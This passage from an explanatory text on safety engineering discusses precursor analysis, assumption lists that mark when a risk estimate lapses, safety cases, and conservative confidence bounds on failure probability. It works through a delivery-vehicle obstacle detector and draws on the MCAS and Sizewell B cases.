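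That was four to five times Rasmussen's estimate, and it took one failed test and no accident to obtain it.

For a fleet of 1,000 delivery vehicles, the precursors are the late, hard stops. These can show that the detector is worse than the fault tree assumes, but they would not reveal every error. If the cause of 5 per cent of the detector's misses also disabled the guard, the fleet would have six collisions a year instead of one, but about 94 late stops instead of 99, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Precursor analysis takes the probability of the remaining steps from the risk model, so any error in that probability carries over into the result. The company would learn more by examining the guard's sensor readings at each late stop to see how close the guard came to failing.

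### Conditions that end an estimate

Analysts can state in advance which changes would make their figure invalid. For the delivery vehicles, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | The estimate lapses if |
|---|---|
| The detector is the version tested | The company retrains or updates it |
| A tenth of obstacles appear at dusk | The share exceeds 15 per cent over a month |
| The guard can stop the vehicle in 15 metres | Anyone raises the speed limit above 10 metres a second |
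| The detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 | The fleet has more than 17 late stops in a month |

If the tree is right, the fleet has about eight late stops a month, and more than 17 would occur by chance in only about two months in 1,000. A list of assumptions with limits like this one shows analysts when to recalculate the risk. Someone responsible for checking such a list would have caught Boeing's decision to give MCAS more authority than the safety assessment allowed for. But the list covers only the assumptions that the analysts know they have made.

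### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that connects a main claim, such as a maximum failure rate, to the evidence for it. Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases are not meant to cover every scenario or to calculate a risk, and suggest using the results of risk models as evidence within them. The people writing the case can then also state how much they doubt each claim.

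Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, show how to include that doubt in the number. Suppose an assessor believes that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most *y*, with doubt *x*. If the claim is wrong, the worst possibility is that the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

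*y* × (1 − *x*) + 1 × *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues, with the added assumption that the accident is certain whenever the argument is unsound. It is very demanding, because to support a figure of one in 1,000, the assessor has to be 99.91 per cent confident that the true figure is below one in 10,000.

A few successful tests help a great deal, because even one rules out a system that always fails. Before testing, an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most one in 2,000 can support a bound of only about one in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound is about one in 1,700. More successes bring it closer to one in 2,000 but never below, unless the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple guard, but hardly for a learned detector. The bound also holds only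 if the tests represent real use and the testers recognise every failure.

Without a numerical level of confidence, it can be unclear what an accepted figure means. The software in the main shutdown system at Sizewell B originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough, and a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. Britain's nuclear safety principles have since required that a team independent of the supplier check the finished software and that the tests be independently assessed, but they do not set a numerical level of confidence.
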